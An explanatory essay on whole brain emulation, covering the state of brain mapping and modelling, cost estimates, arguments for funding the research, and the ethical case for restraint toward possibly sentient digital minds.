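# The moral status of digital minds and the ethics of funding brain emulation before it is known to work

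## What brain emulation is and how far it has got

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy a particular brain into software that behaves as that brain would. The usual plan is to scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, described a model faithful enough to behave much as the original did, and added that its makers might copy a brain's intelligence without understanding it. Nobody has yet convincingly emulated any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons.

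The standard reference is a "roadmap" that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom issued in 2008. It came out of a conference where experts from the relevant fields tried to work out a path to the technology, according to *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011). Shores, a philosopher, observed that the path also depends on philosophical assumptions, which Sandberg and Bostrom set out to defend. Those assumptions also matter to ethicists, because a copy that works as the brain did might feel something.

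Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A dog with a thorn in its paw is sentient, but a thermostat almost certainly feels nothing, even though it also detects and responds to its surroundings. A being has moral status, or is a moral patient, if its interests count for their own sake. Kicking the dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing the thermostat wrongs at most its owner. A digital mind would be a computer system with subjective experience, if such a thing is possible. The moral worry about emulation is that a program copied from the dog's brain might also be sentient and have moral status. Whether it would depends on disputed theories of consciousness.

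People who argue about whether emulation is "feasible" often mean different things. Emulation is possible in principle if nothing in physics or in the nature of minds stops software from doing what a brain does. It is achievable in practice if researchers can build the instruments and gather the data, and affordable if somebody can pay for the work. A mouse emulation, for example, could be possible in principle and still unachievable, because no instrument can record the deep parts of a living mouse brain cell by cell. A wiring map of the same brain looks achievable, and the dispute is over whether it would cost a hundred million dollars or twenty billion.

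### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent account of the science. It uses the 2008 roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches what a system does without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. An emulation also reproduces those causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that the model behaves like the original for the same reasons.

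A language model trained on one person's diary may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Scientists also use "brain simulation" more loosely, to mean any computer model of brain activity, however crude. Everything anyone has built so far is a brain simulation in this sense.

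The definition leaves the level of detail open. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, notes that the possible levels run from spiking neurons down to the random movements of every molecule, and a modeller who may choose the level could call almost anything an emulation. The 2025 group therefore set a floor, the "minimal brain emulation". In the summary that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, published online, such a model must:

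- cover approximately all the neurons in the brain;
- take its connections from an accurate map of the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- treat each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold;
- run on the timescale of spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons fire, which means milliseconds.

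A model that meets this minimum standard is only a candidate emulation. Researchers measure how faithful it is separately, by comparing its predictions with the living animal. Schons uses a stricter working definition of "biologically faithful" emulation, which also requires the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several electrically distinct compartments, interacting chemical modulators and a virtual body.

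The threshold for "approximately all" varies. The original report sets it at 90 percent of neurons for a whole brain, while the online summary raises it to 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. The best-known model of the fruit fly brain contains about 127,400 neurons, or 91 percent of the usual figure of 140,000, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

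An emulation project needs to record a brain's activity, map its structure and then build a working model from both.

Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. Electrodes can time individual spikes to the millisecond, but they reach only hundreds to a few thousand neurons at once. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons to glow when active, then film them through a microscope. They have followed about a million neurons this way in a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer, but the films typically run at 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to catch every spike. Voltage imaging is fast enough, and one team has used it on roughly 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, though the data come from a single fish. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that no experiment has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any organism's brain.

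Researchers need to interfere with neurons as well as watch them, because passive recordings show which cells fire together but seldom show which cell drives which. With optogenetics, they use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and see what changes elsewhere.

Mapping happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes joins two cells or splits one, and people correct these mistakes by hand, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. It doesn't show the neurons' activity, and the electron microscope picks up very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a cell fires.

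Modellers then give each neuron a set of equations. In the simplest spiking version, a neuron has a voltage that rises with incoming signals, leaks away over time and triggers a spike at a threshold. More elaborate versions track the flow of charge through individual types of ion channel. The modellers adjust the unknown values until the model reproduces part of the recorded activity, then test it on recordings they held back. They can also connect the model to a simulated body and compare its movements with the animal's.

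Mapping a brain kills the animal, so researchers who want matched data from the same individual must record its brain activity first and map its brain afterwards. Such datasets are very rare. The team's short overview for funders, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), identifies a lack of data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

### From the worm to the human brain

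The table follows the 2025 report, with the shares of neurons recorded taken from Schons's guide.

| Organism | Neurons | Wiring map | Activity recording | Notable model | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten datasets from separate animals | About 50% of neurons | 136 neurons driving a simulated body in a zigzag crawl | Chemical signalling; electrical properties of most cells |
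| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; proofreading unfinished | About 80%, roughly once a second | Single circuits, one of them steering a swimming robot | Finished map; whole-brain recording at spike speed |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | About 1% | 127,400 neurons, tested on feeding and grooming | Resting activity; chemical modulators; link to a body |
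| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About 2%, near the surface | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex | Whole-brain map; recording from deep regions |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | About 0%; around 100 cells at once during surgery | All 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring | Nearly everything except raw neuron count |

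The fruit fly provides the best evidence of what a complete wiring map makes possible. Shiu and colleagues built their 2024 model from the connectome of an adult female. They used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to sort the neurons broadly into those that excite the cells they connect to and those that inhibit them, and they took the weight of every connection from the map. The only free parameter scaled how strongly every synapse affects the next cell. They set it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. Then they activated other sensory neurons in the model, silenced some cells, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 predictions.

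That is impressive for a model with a single adjustable number, but it is narrower than it sounds. Shiu and colleagues concentrated on two circuits that biologists already knew well, and calibrated the model on one of them. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, unlike a living fly's. It has no body, no chemical modulation beyond simple excitation and inhibition, and no gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons.

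At the other end of the table, the neuron count can mislead. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that they needed about 14,000 graphics processors, and that the model ran at 1/120th of natural speed for about five minutes of biological time. The researchers extrapolated the model's wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show a single cell. Each neuron had about 600 synapses on average, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The run was a feasibility test for supercomputers and gave little evidence about whether a human brain can be emulated. By the 2025 definitions, the model falls well short of an emulation.

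### What a map would cost, and why the estimates diverge

In 2023 Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, estimated what it would take to map every connection in a mouse brain. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

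Almost all of that money is wages. Wellcome estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, and dividing the cost by the labour gives $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a way around the proofreading bottleneck, adapted the same estimate and added $400 million a year over two years for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer. It attributes more than 95 percent of the total to proofreading, but by its own numbers that is true only at the top of the cost range, and the share at the bottom is closer to 86 percent. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reduces Wellcome's estimate to 15 years and $10 billion, though the often-quoted price of a mouse connectome was originally a range.

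Schons now believes that the job could take about five years and $100 million. He bases this on three techniques:

- **Expansion microscopy.** Researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer that swells, enlarging it up to twenty times, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve connections that once required an electron microscope.
- **Protein barcodes.** E11 Bio makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins. Coloured antibodies then give the cells distinct colours, and software can match two fragments of one neuron across a gap.
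- **Automated proofreading.** PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour with, in Schons's words, "very high accuracy".

Spread over 70 million neurons, Wellcome's totals come to roughly $100 to $300 per neuron, while the newer estimate of $100 million comes to about $1.40. Schons's own guide puts the current cost at around $100 per neuron for animals with fewer than a million neurons and over $1,000 for mice. The overview for funders shows costs falling toward about $1 per neuron by 2030. Both estimates could be right, because the $100 million figure depends on prices that researchers have yet to reach, while Wellcome costed the methods available in 2023.

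The optimism has some basis. For small animals, the cost per neuron has already fallen more than a hundredfold from the estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome. But the newer techniques have been shown to work only on tiny samples. E11 Bio's barcodes improved the accuracy of automatic tracing eightfold over single-colour methods in about 10 million cubic microns (0.01 cubic millimetres) of mouse hippocampus. A whole mouse brain is about 45,000 times larger. At PATHFINDER's quoted rate, a brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take about 6.7 million hours of work. Spending the entire $100 million on those hours would pay $15 for each, with nothing left for microscopes. That could cover computer time but not skilled people, so the estimate needs barcodes and software to remove nearly all the human labour, which nobody has shown at scale.

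A map is also only part of an emulation. The overview for funders estimates that a full project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for an animal with under a million neurons, $1 billion or more for a mouse, and $10 billion or more for a human, which it compares to the Human Genome Project or CERN. The human figure can only be a minimum, because even at the hoped-for $1 per neuron, mapping 86 billion neurons would cost $86 billion before any recording or modelling began.

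Running the finished model looks like the lesser problem for small brains, since a modern laptop can handle an insect-sized one. It looks like a serious problem for large brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of working memory and about 10 exaflops, or ten billion billion calculations a second.

### Doubts about whether it can be done in practice

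More money would not remove every obstacle. The most basic one is that nobody can yet work out a brain's activity from its wiring map. The map shows which neurons touch and how many synapses join them, but not how strongly one neuron influences another at a given moment or what each does without input from others.

Biologists have had a map of the worm's nervous system since 1986, and critics reasonably ask why there is still no convincing digital worm. Randi and colleagues found part of the answer by stimulating individual neurons in the worm's head and measuring how the signals spread, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often spread differently than expected from the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules of this kind, and Zanichelli and colleagues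 found no simulation of the worm that accounts for them.

Learning neural activity directly from recordings takes a great deal of data. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on calcium recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. If their scaling trend holds, predicting roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, even though each worm has only 300 neurons. The networks are also not designed to reproduce the biological causes of the activity, so even a successful one would be a simulation in the strict sense rather than an emulation.

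The fly model, by contrast, recovered a good deal of function from structure plus one adjusted number, which suggests that the wiring carries most of the information in some circuits. The worm and fly results are compatible if circuits differ in how much they depend on diffuse chemical signals, but nobody knows how much a mammal's brain depends on them.

That matters because the missing activity data may never become available for mammals. Light scatters in brain tissue, which confines cell-by-cell imaging to the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no current or easily foreseeable technology, apart from speculative ones, that could record all 70 million of a mouse's neurons at useful speed. Schons thinks that robust whole-brain recording in mice may not come until late this century, if at all. The proposed workaround is to learn the rules that link structure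 to function in small animals, where both can be measured, and then apply them to larger brains. This is a sensible research plan, but it relies on the unproven assumption that rules learned in flies and fish carry over to mammals.

A model can also match a brain's activity without having the right mechanism, because different combinations of settings can produce similar activity. The Blue Brain Project, a long-running Swiss effort to model rodent brains, built a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons from rat cortex. Its researchers had no connectome, so they inferred the wiring largely from which simulated branches passed close to one another. The model's activity resembled that of real tissue in several tests, but this does not show that they found the right mechanism. Modellers can narrow the possibilities by intervening, for example by silencing the same cells in the model and in the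 animal, but they cannot currently do this cell by cell in a human brain.

It is also unclear how much detail a faithful copy needs. Besides neurons and synapses, it might have to include hormones, gap junctions, non-neuronal cells called glia, and the states of individual molecules. The answer matters for memory. If long-term memories consist mainly of which neurons connect and how strongly, a good enough map might preserve them. If part of a memory lies in molecules inside the cell, a map of the wiring would miss it, and a model built from that map could reproduce the anatomy correctly but not the memories. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the required detail as an empirical question, to be settled by finding out which features a model can leave out. That is persuasive for behaviour, which researchers can test, but less helpful for anything that behaviour does not reveal.

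In *Everything and more*, a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that optimism about emulation may be misplaced. He grants that the optimism is understandable, because computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, is popular and plausible on independent grounds, and connectomics is well funded. But he argues that emulation is at best no more compelling than other remote routes to superintelligence, and that hopes of using it to escape death are no better founded. He ends with considerations in favour of a biological theory of consciousness.

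On one reconstruction, part of Mandelbaum's argument starts from "phenomenal overflow", the idea that people experience more than they can report or use. He thinks there is good evidence for overflow, and if it exists, what an experience feels like cannot depend on the connectome alone. The next premise is that people need the right feelings to want and avoid things in the way that moves them to act. An emulation built from the connectome would therefore lack ordinary motivation.

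The economist Robin Hanson, who has long written about societies of emulations, replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He found three definite claims in the paper and judged two true but long familiar and the third false. He also complained that Mandelbaum compares emulation with other routes to superintelligence without discussing any of them. Even if every step of Mandelbaum's overflow argument holds, its conclusion applies only to models built from a connectome alone. The 2025 criteria already require more than that, and a modeller who learned that some molecular process mattered could try to include it. To rule out emulation altogether, Mandelbaum would need the stronger claim that no computation can stand in for the biology, which the overflow argument does not establish.

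### What people in the field expect

Forecasts come mostly from people with a stake in the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly in three to eight years, and of a human brain in perhaps a few decades. Its article is not independent of the 2025 report, because it drew on that report and one of the report's five authors works at the institute. Another of the five, Philip Shiu, discloses that he holds equity in the company Eon Systems. These ties don't make the forecasts wrong, but outsiders have produced few others to compare them with.

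McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed biostasis practitioners about memory and preservation in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. Biostasis is the long-term preservation of human bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. The researchers invited 46 practitioners between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. Most had worked in research, and 59 percent had been involved for ten years or more.

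One question was whether the structural basis of long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Of the 21 respondents who chose a standard answer, 17 (81 percent) agreed, six of them strongly. Three were unsure or neutral and one disagreed. The one other respondent accepted the statement but warned against ignoring molecular details.

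Respondents also answered a question about what measurement would make them more than 95 percent confident that a preserved brain still held most of a person's long-term memories and the information critical to identity. Seventeen chose high-resolution imaging showing that the brain's wiring could be traced. Four said no indirect measurement of this kind could persuade them.

These numbers have some value as a record of what committed practitioners believe, but they are weak evidence about memory itself. One changed answer would move the result by about five percentage points, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose this field are likely to be more optimistic than scientists at large. The 81 percent is no substitute for a poll of neuroscientists who study memory. The wording also matters, because someone can believe that memory lies "primarily" in connections and still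 think that a copy without the molecular part would be badly damaged.

The same respondents considered how a person preserved by today's methods might one day be revived. They thought whole brain emulation would most likely arrive first, but rated molecular nanotechnology nearly as likely to be technically feasible. They disagreed about whether running the emulation would bring the person back.

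## The case for funding the research now

Most people who want brain emulation funded accept that it may never work. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) called parts of their roadmap speculative and the whole a first draft. Supporters still think the research is worth funding, for benefits ranging from treating epilepsy to keeping particular people alive. A wiring map or a model of one brain region might be enough to help an epilepsy patient, even if nobody ever emulates a whole brain, but keeping someone alive as software would require a complete and accurate emulation of that person's brain.

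### Understanding the brain and its disorders

A faithful emulation would let a neuroscientist watch every neuron at once, switch off any cell and rerun the same moment as often as she liked, which no living brain allows. Zanichelli and colleagues report that many scientists hope for basic insight into perception, memory and decision-making, while clinicians see a way to test neurological and psychiatric treatments faster and more cheaply than in living subjects.

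Some of the benefits could come early. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even a "parts list" of the brain, giving the shape of its neurons and the location, size and type of its synapses, would help brain research as genomics helped cell biology. The neuroscientist Tony Zador makes a medical case for brain maps in a podcast excerpt on Carboncopies' *Press Inquiries* page. He says that most neuropsychiatric disorders, including schizophrenia, autism and depression, arise from disrupted circuits. If he is right, researchers could look for the faults by comparing maps of healthy and affected brains, without simulating anything, though they would miss faults in chemical signalling.

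In November 2025 the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners announced a partial brain model, a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. The team had no full wiring map, so it worked from the institute's databases of cell types and connections. The partners want to use the simulation to watch how damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spreads through the network. So far the achievement is technical, and the announcement contains no finding about either disease. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project and co-wrote the 2025 report, said the run made the team confident that much larger models are achievable. Human models are part of the long-term goal.

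Researchers at Stanford built a useful model with much less biological detail. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes their "digital twin" of the part of the mouse brain that processes vision. They trained an AI model on recordings of neurons from mice watching film clips, and it could then predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos. Andreas Tolias, the study's senior author, told Stanford Medicine that an accurate model lets scientists do many more experiments. By the 2025 definitions, the twin is a simulation because the researchers fitted it to the neurons' responses rather than to the causes of those responses. Private donors are now paying for a Stanford digital twin of the human brain, according to press coverage listed by the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute. Its makers plan to train it on MRI and other recordings,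 which are too coarse to show single cells.

The medical case therefore supports maps and partial models better than it supports full emulation. Someone who wants to understand seizures probably needs a good model of the cortex, and it is hard to see what a copy of one particular brain would add. A finished emulation would be excellent for experiments, but it wouldn't automatically explain anything, since its makers could copy a brain without understanding it. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that he did not understand what he could not create, but it doesn't follow that people understand everything they create.

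Supporters also expect engineering benefits, which again require only circuits and partial models. Schons estimates that a fruit fly walks, flies, fights and courts for its entire life on about 0.014 kilocalories. He thinks AI and robotics could do much more if engineers knew how brains process information so efficiently.

### Replacing laboratory animals

IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, describes an emulated animal as "the ideal lab animal". Laboratories could experiment on the software instead of living mice. Schons is more cautious, pointing out that drug developers would still need physical experiments, just as aircraft designers still use wind tunnels although they have simulations. He expects models to help researchers choose which neurons or brain areas to target. The Stanford twin could play this role for vision. Researchers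 can try many images on the model and test only the most promising on real mice, so even a partial model would spare some animals.

Replacing animal tests entirely would require simulating a whole animal in software, and researchers would use many living animals to develop that simulation. Sandberg himself said in a talk covered by Gizmodo that simulating animal tests requires accurate simulations, and that building those will probably require tests on animals.

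Even a finished emulation might not solve the problem, because a model accurate enough to replace an animal may also be able to suffer. Suppose a company wants to test a painkiller on an emulated mouse. The result is useful only if the emulation responds to injury as a real mouse does, through the same processing. If pain consists of that processing, the emulated mouse is in pain. If the modellers leave out whatever makes pain hurt, they can't fully trust the test, because the drug may act on the missing part. In a passage in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg argues that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail shows the same cruel impulse.

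If experience requires living tissue, software could copy everything a mouse does and feel nothing, and using it instead of mice in painful experiments would be a clear gain. Nobody can currently check whether experience does require living tissue. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real ones. A laboratory that followed this proposal would gain much less by moving its painful experiments into software.

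The dilemma hardly applies to a model of visual cortex that predicts responses to film clips. It is most serious for research on pain, fear and depression, where replacing animals with models would also spare them the most suffering. Schons hopes that brain models might reveal which firing patterns make a life miserable or blissful, but researchers might have to run a pattern to confirm that it produces misery.

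### Preserving and extending lives

Some supporters want brain emulation mainly as a way to survive, and the sooner it works, the better the odds for people alive today. Carboncopies, a foundation that the neuroscientist Randal Koene started with Suzanne Gildert in 2010, wants to achieve emulation "as soon as possible". Its members point out that people can back up a program or move it to a better machine, but can't do either with a brain. The introduction to a talk by Koene, in Carboncopies' *Episode 1*, describes the aim as preserving, restoring and even improving mental experience beyond the limits of biology.

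Patients could benefit earlier from neuroprosthetics, devices that take over the work of damaged brain tissue. Such a device needs a good model of only one region, and the patient remains the same living person throughout. Carboncopies sees progress with these devices as evidence that engineers could, in principle, replace all of a brain's functions if they had enough data about its structure and activity. But success with one region does not show that engineers could copy every region, or that the patient would survive having them all replaced.

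Survival as software requires more of the technology than any other benefit. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "mind emulation", which is accurate enough to produce the effects of a mind, from a "person emulation", which reproduces one particular mind. Only a person emulation could serve as someone's back-up, and they say even this depends on the cost and on whether worries about identity can be answered. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many individuals, so these emulations would not preserve any particular person. His optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and he allows for a delay of 20 to 50 years. Someone aged 40 in 2026 would be about 62 at the optimistic date and between 82 and 112 after the delay.

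A preserved person would also have to keep learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 assessment on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the critical uncertainty. Most current models keep connection strengths fixed, so such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. To fix that, modellers need to know how synapses change over hours and days, which depends on chemistry that nobody can yet track in an intact brain. Small disturbances to that chemistry have large effects. Benzodiazepines, for example, impair memory, and some antidepressants alter emotional processing. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out recognisable and then gradually change, much as a person does under long-term drug use.

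### Human-like minds as a safer form of AI

Some people hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. Zanichelli and colleagues list this hope among the motives for brain emulation research, and it was Schons's main reason for entering the field. In his Asimov Press essay, he writes that he is now less certain because AI is developing so fast, and he puts more weight on the scientific uses.

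The LessWrong assessment gives a fuller argument that emulation would come too late. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the thinking people do, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Experts' estimates for when a human brain will be emulated start in the mid-2040s and usually refer to running the emulation for a few seconds.

AGI might then speed up the work on emulation, but some steps would still take months:

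- **Learning how neurons change (3 to 12 months).** Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature before experiments can start.
- **Testing on a mouse (2 to 4 months).** Researchers would have to scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it and compare the result with the animal's behaviour.
- **Scanning a human brain (2 to 4 months).** The scan destroys the brain, so researchers could not go back for information they had missed.

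These steps mostly have to happen in order. By one estimate, they would take about six months if nearly everything goes right, and more realistically over a year. AI would keep improving in the meantime.

The emulation would also be expensive to run. It would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, and would run at no more than about five times human speed. The author's central estimate for running it is $40,000 an hour, so one hour of human-equivalent work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Copying trusted experts to supervise AI would therefore cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring them. The author also doubts that an emulated person would be easier to trust than an AI system whose internal states engineers can inspect.

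The author thinks emulation might matter a great deal in one scenario, where governments agree to halt AI development and emulations arrive before the halt collapses. Spending $100 million before AGI might bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. That helps only if the halt collapses in the 0.3 months between the earlier arrival date and the original one. The probability of this is about *hΔe*^(−*hT*), where *h* is the halt's monthly chance of collapsing (assumed constant), *T* is the number of months emulations take to build, and *Δ* is the number of months the money saves. The probability is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals *Δ*/(*eT*), or about 0.9 percent if *T* is 12 months.

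The author settles on 0.3 percent as more realistic, then multiplies it by a 1 percent chance that emulations are useful and the world agrees to a halt. The last factor is a reduction of ten percentage points in existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or its prospects, if the emulations arrive in time. The product is a risk reduction of about three in a million for $100 million. By the same method, a $10 million investment reduces risk about 30 times as much per dollar as a $1 billion one.

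These inputs are guesses. The author calls the calculation deliberately stylised and used the AI model Claude extensively for the estimates and the writing. The argument about timing is stronger because it requires little more than that AGI arrive well before a human emulation, which is consistent with Schons's dates for emulation. It would weaken if AI progress stalled for decades. The assessment also leaves out any longer-term role for emulations. Neuroscience research on how people form values might still help with AI safety, but the author expects that help to come long before anyone completes an emulation.

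### The argument from discovery

Supporters of funding brain emulation now argue that only research can settle whether it is possible. They reply to critics, who reasonably ask why anyone should pay for an unproven technology, that a funder who demanded proof of feasibility first would be refusing to pay for the work that could supply it. Sandberg and Bostrom defended their roadmap similarly, arguing that when the stakes might be extremely high, even weak methods of investigation are better than ignoring the question.

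This is an argument against always demanding proof first, but it doesn't show how much to spend. An experiment is worth paying for when its result could change a larger decision. Suppose a mouse emulation would cost $1 billion, would be worth $3 billion if it worked, and has a one in five chance of working. A funder who pays for it without testing first loses $400 million on average. Now suppose a $100 million zebrafish project would show beforehand whether the mouse project would succeed. Four times out of five, she stops after losing the $100 million. One time in five, she continues and ends up $1.9 billion ahead, so she gains $300 million on average. The value and the odds are invented, but the two costs are close to Schons's estimates.

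The example assumes that results in fish would settle the question, but they would settle only part of it. A failure in fish would make success in mice less likely, but after a success researchers would still be unable to record the deep parts of a mouse's brain. The funder must also be willing to stop, which is difficult without an agreed test of failure. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating an emulation.

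Sandberg and Bostrom adopted a stricter rule from the writer Nick Szabo, called "falsifiable design". People who propose an untested technology should list their untested assumptions and design experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Szabo thinks nobody should base an important decision on a proposal that lacks these. The 2025 report's "detail-first" strategy comes close to meeting this standard. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same worms, fish and flies, find out which details matter, and use validated emulations of these animals to justify larger investments in research on mammals.

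Large commitments made before such results have a poor precedent. The European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade, had goals related to those of the Blue Brain Project. Schons grants that several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder to reach than expected, although it produced useful tools and data. For the returns on big science, he cites the Human Genome Project, with an estimated 140-fold economic return, and the Apollo programme, with seven- to eightfold. Both are famous successes, and the Human Brain Project is a closer comparison for brain emulation.

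Experiments can show whether a model behaves like a mouse, but they can't show in the same way whether it feels anything. The argument from discovery is therefore much stronger for the early work on maps and small circuits than for the last step of building a faithful emulation. If researchers built one of a mouse to find out whether it could be done, they would already have created an animal that might suffer.

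## The case for restraint on behalf of minds that might be created

People who want limits on emulation don't claim to know that an emulated mouse would suffer. They say that it might, and that researchers could do a great deal of harm before anybody found out. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An emulation might be sentient.
2. If it is, people could harm it through faulty construction, confinement, deletion or painful experiments.
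3. Copies are cheap, so the same harm could happen thousands of times.
4. Safeguards are easier to set up before the technology exists than afterwards.
5. So limits should come before the emulations do.

The case for restraint leaves open what the limits should be. Some philosophers would let researchers emulate a mouse if they treated the emulation like a live mouse, while others would stop them from building it.

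### From a possible mind to a need for limits

The first premise is modest. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* illustrates it with a coma patient. If doctors don't know whether the patient can feel, they still shouldn't inject a drug that would cause agony if he can. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) apply the same reasoning to emulations, arguing that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it is a moral patient. For a working human emulation, they consider an estimate of at least 50 percent reasonable and one below 1 percent unreasonable. These figures are the two philosophers' own judgements, and they apply only to a complete human emulation, not to today's fruit fly models.

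To show what could go wrong, Bradley and Saad tell a story set in 2080. A company called OpenMind builds Emma, an emulation averaged from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers adjust her by trial and error until her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and then keep adjusting her until it resembles a healthy adult's. Then they test whether she is safe. They trick her into believing she has escaped, erase her memory when she chooses badly, and induce fear or stress when she has unwelcome thoughts. They delete many versions of her along the way.

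Bradley and Saad list ten possible wrongs in this treatment: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Several, such as disenfranchisement, require a mind like a human's. But a sentient digital mouse could still suffer, and its makers could create it for a purpose that harms it. Bradley and Saad also warn of "alien harms", kinds of suffering that humans can't undergo or imagine.

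The story's timescales are less convincing. Emma goes through about 10 million subjective years of testing in just under two calendar years at one stage. That would require either a single emulation running at about five million times human speed or a vast number of copies. In the LessWrong assessment of running costs, the expected speed was no more than about five times human speed. Bradley and Saad say that the story isn't a forecast, and deceiving or hurting Emma could be wrong whatever the number of years. But their argument that the expected harm is enormous even at a 1 percent chance of sentience relies on long processing times and many copies.

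Even a well-meaning company could harm a digital mind by mistake. In a passage that Gizmodo reproduced, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants with severe mental impairments. He wrote that they might experience their own defects and would have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged human emulations that people would have a duty to look after. Researchers already use large simulations to study disease. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 simulation of the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. Its makers remarked that virtual interventions, unlike those on patients, have no limitations. Nothing suggests that this simulation felt anything, but taking the same attitude towards a faithful emulation would be dangerous.

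Deletion is harder to judge. If someone destroys an emulation and restores it from a backup, it loses only the memories formed since the backup. Sandberg described this to Live Science as a partial death that seems less bad than an ordinary one. But Bradley and Saad argue that saving backups at best lowers the risk of wrongful destruction while adding to wrongful creation, and they ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups wrongfully.

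Bradley and Saad also argue that a developer can't justify harming an emulation by giving it a good life overall. They borrow an analogy from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: someone who punches a colleague can't justify it by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. The finished Emma's pleasure is an even weaker justification for harming the versions that the company has already deleted.

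The third premise applies more to some animals than to others. Bradley and Saad expect emulations to cost far more to develop than to run, which would encourage their makers to sell copies. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe rapid copying as one way digital minds could gain very large moral claims. They also discuss possible "super-beneficiaries", which would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, and "super-patients", whose moral status would exceed a human's.

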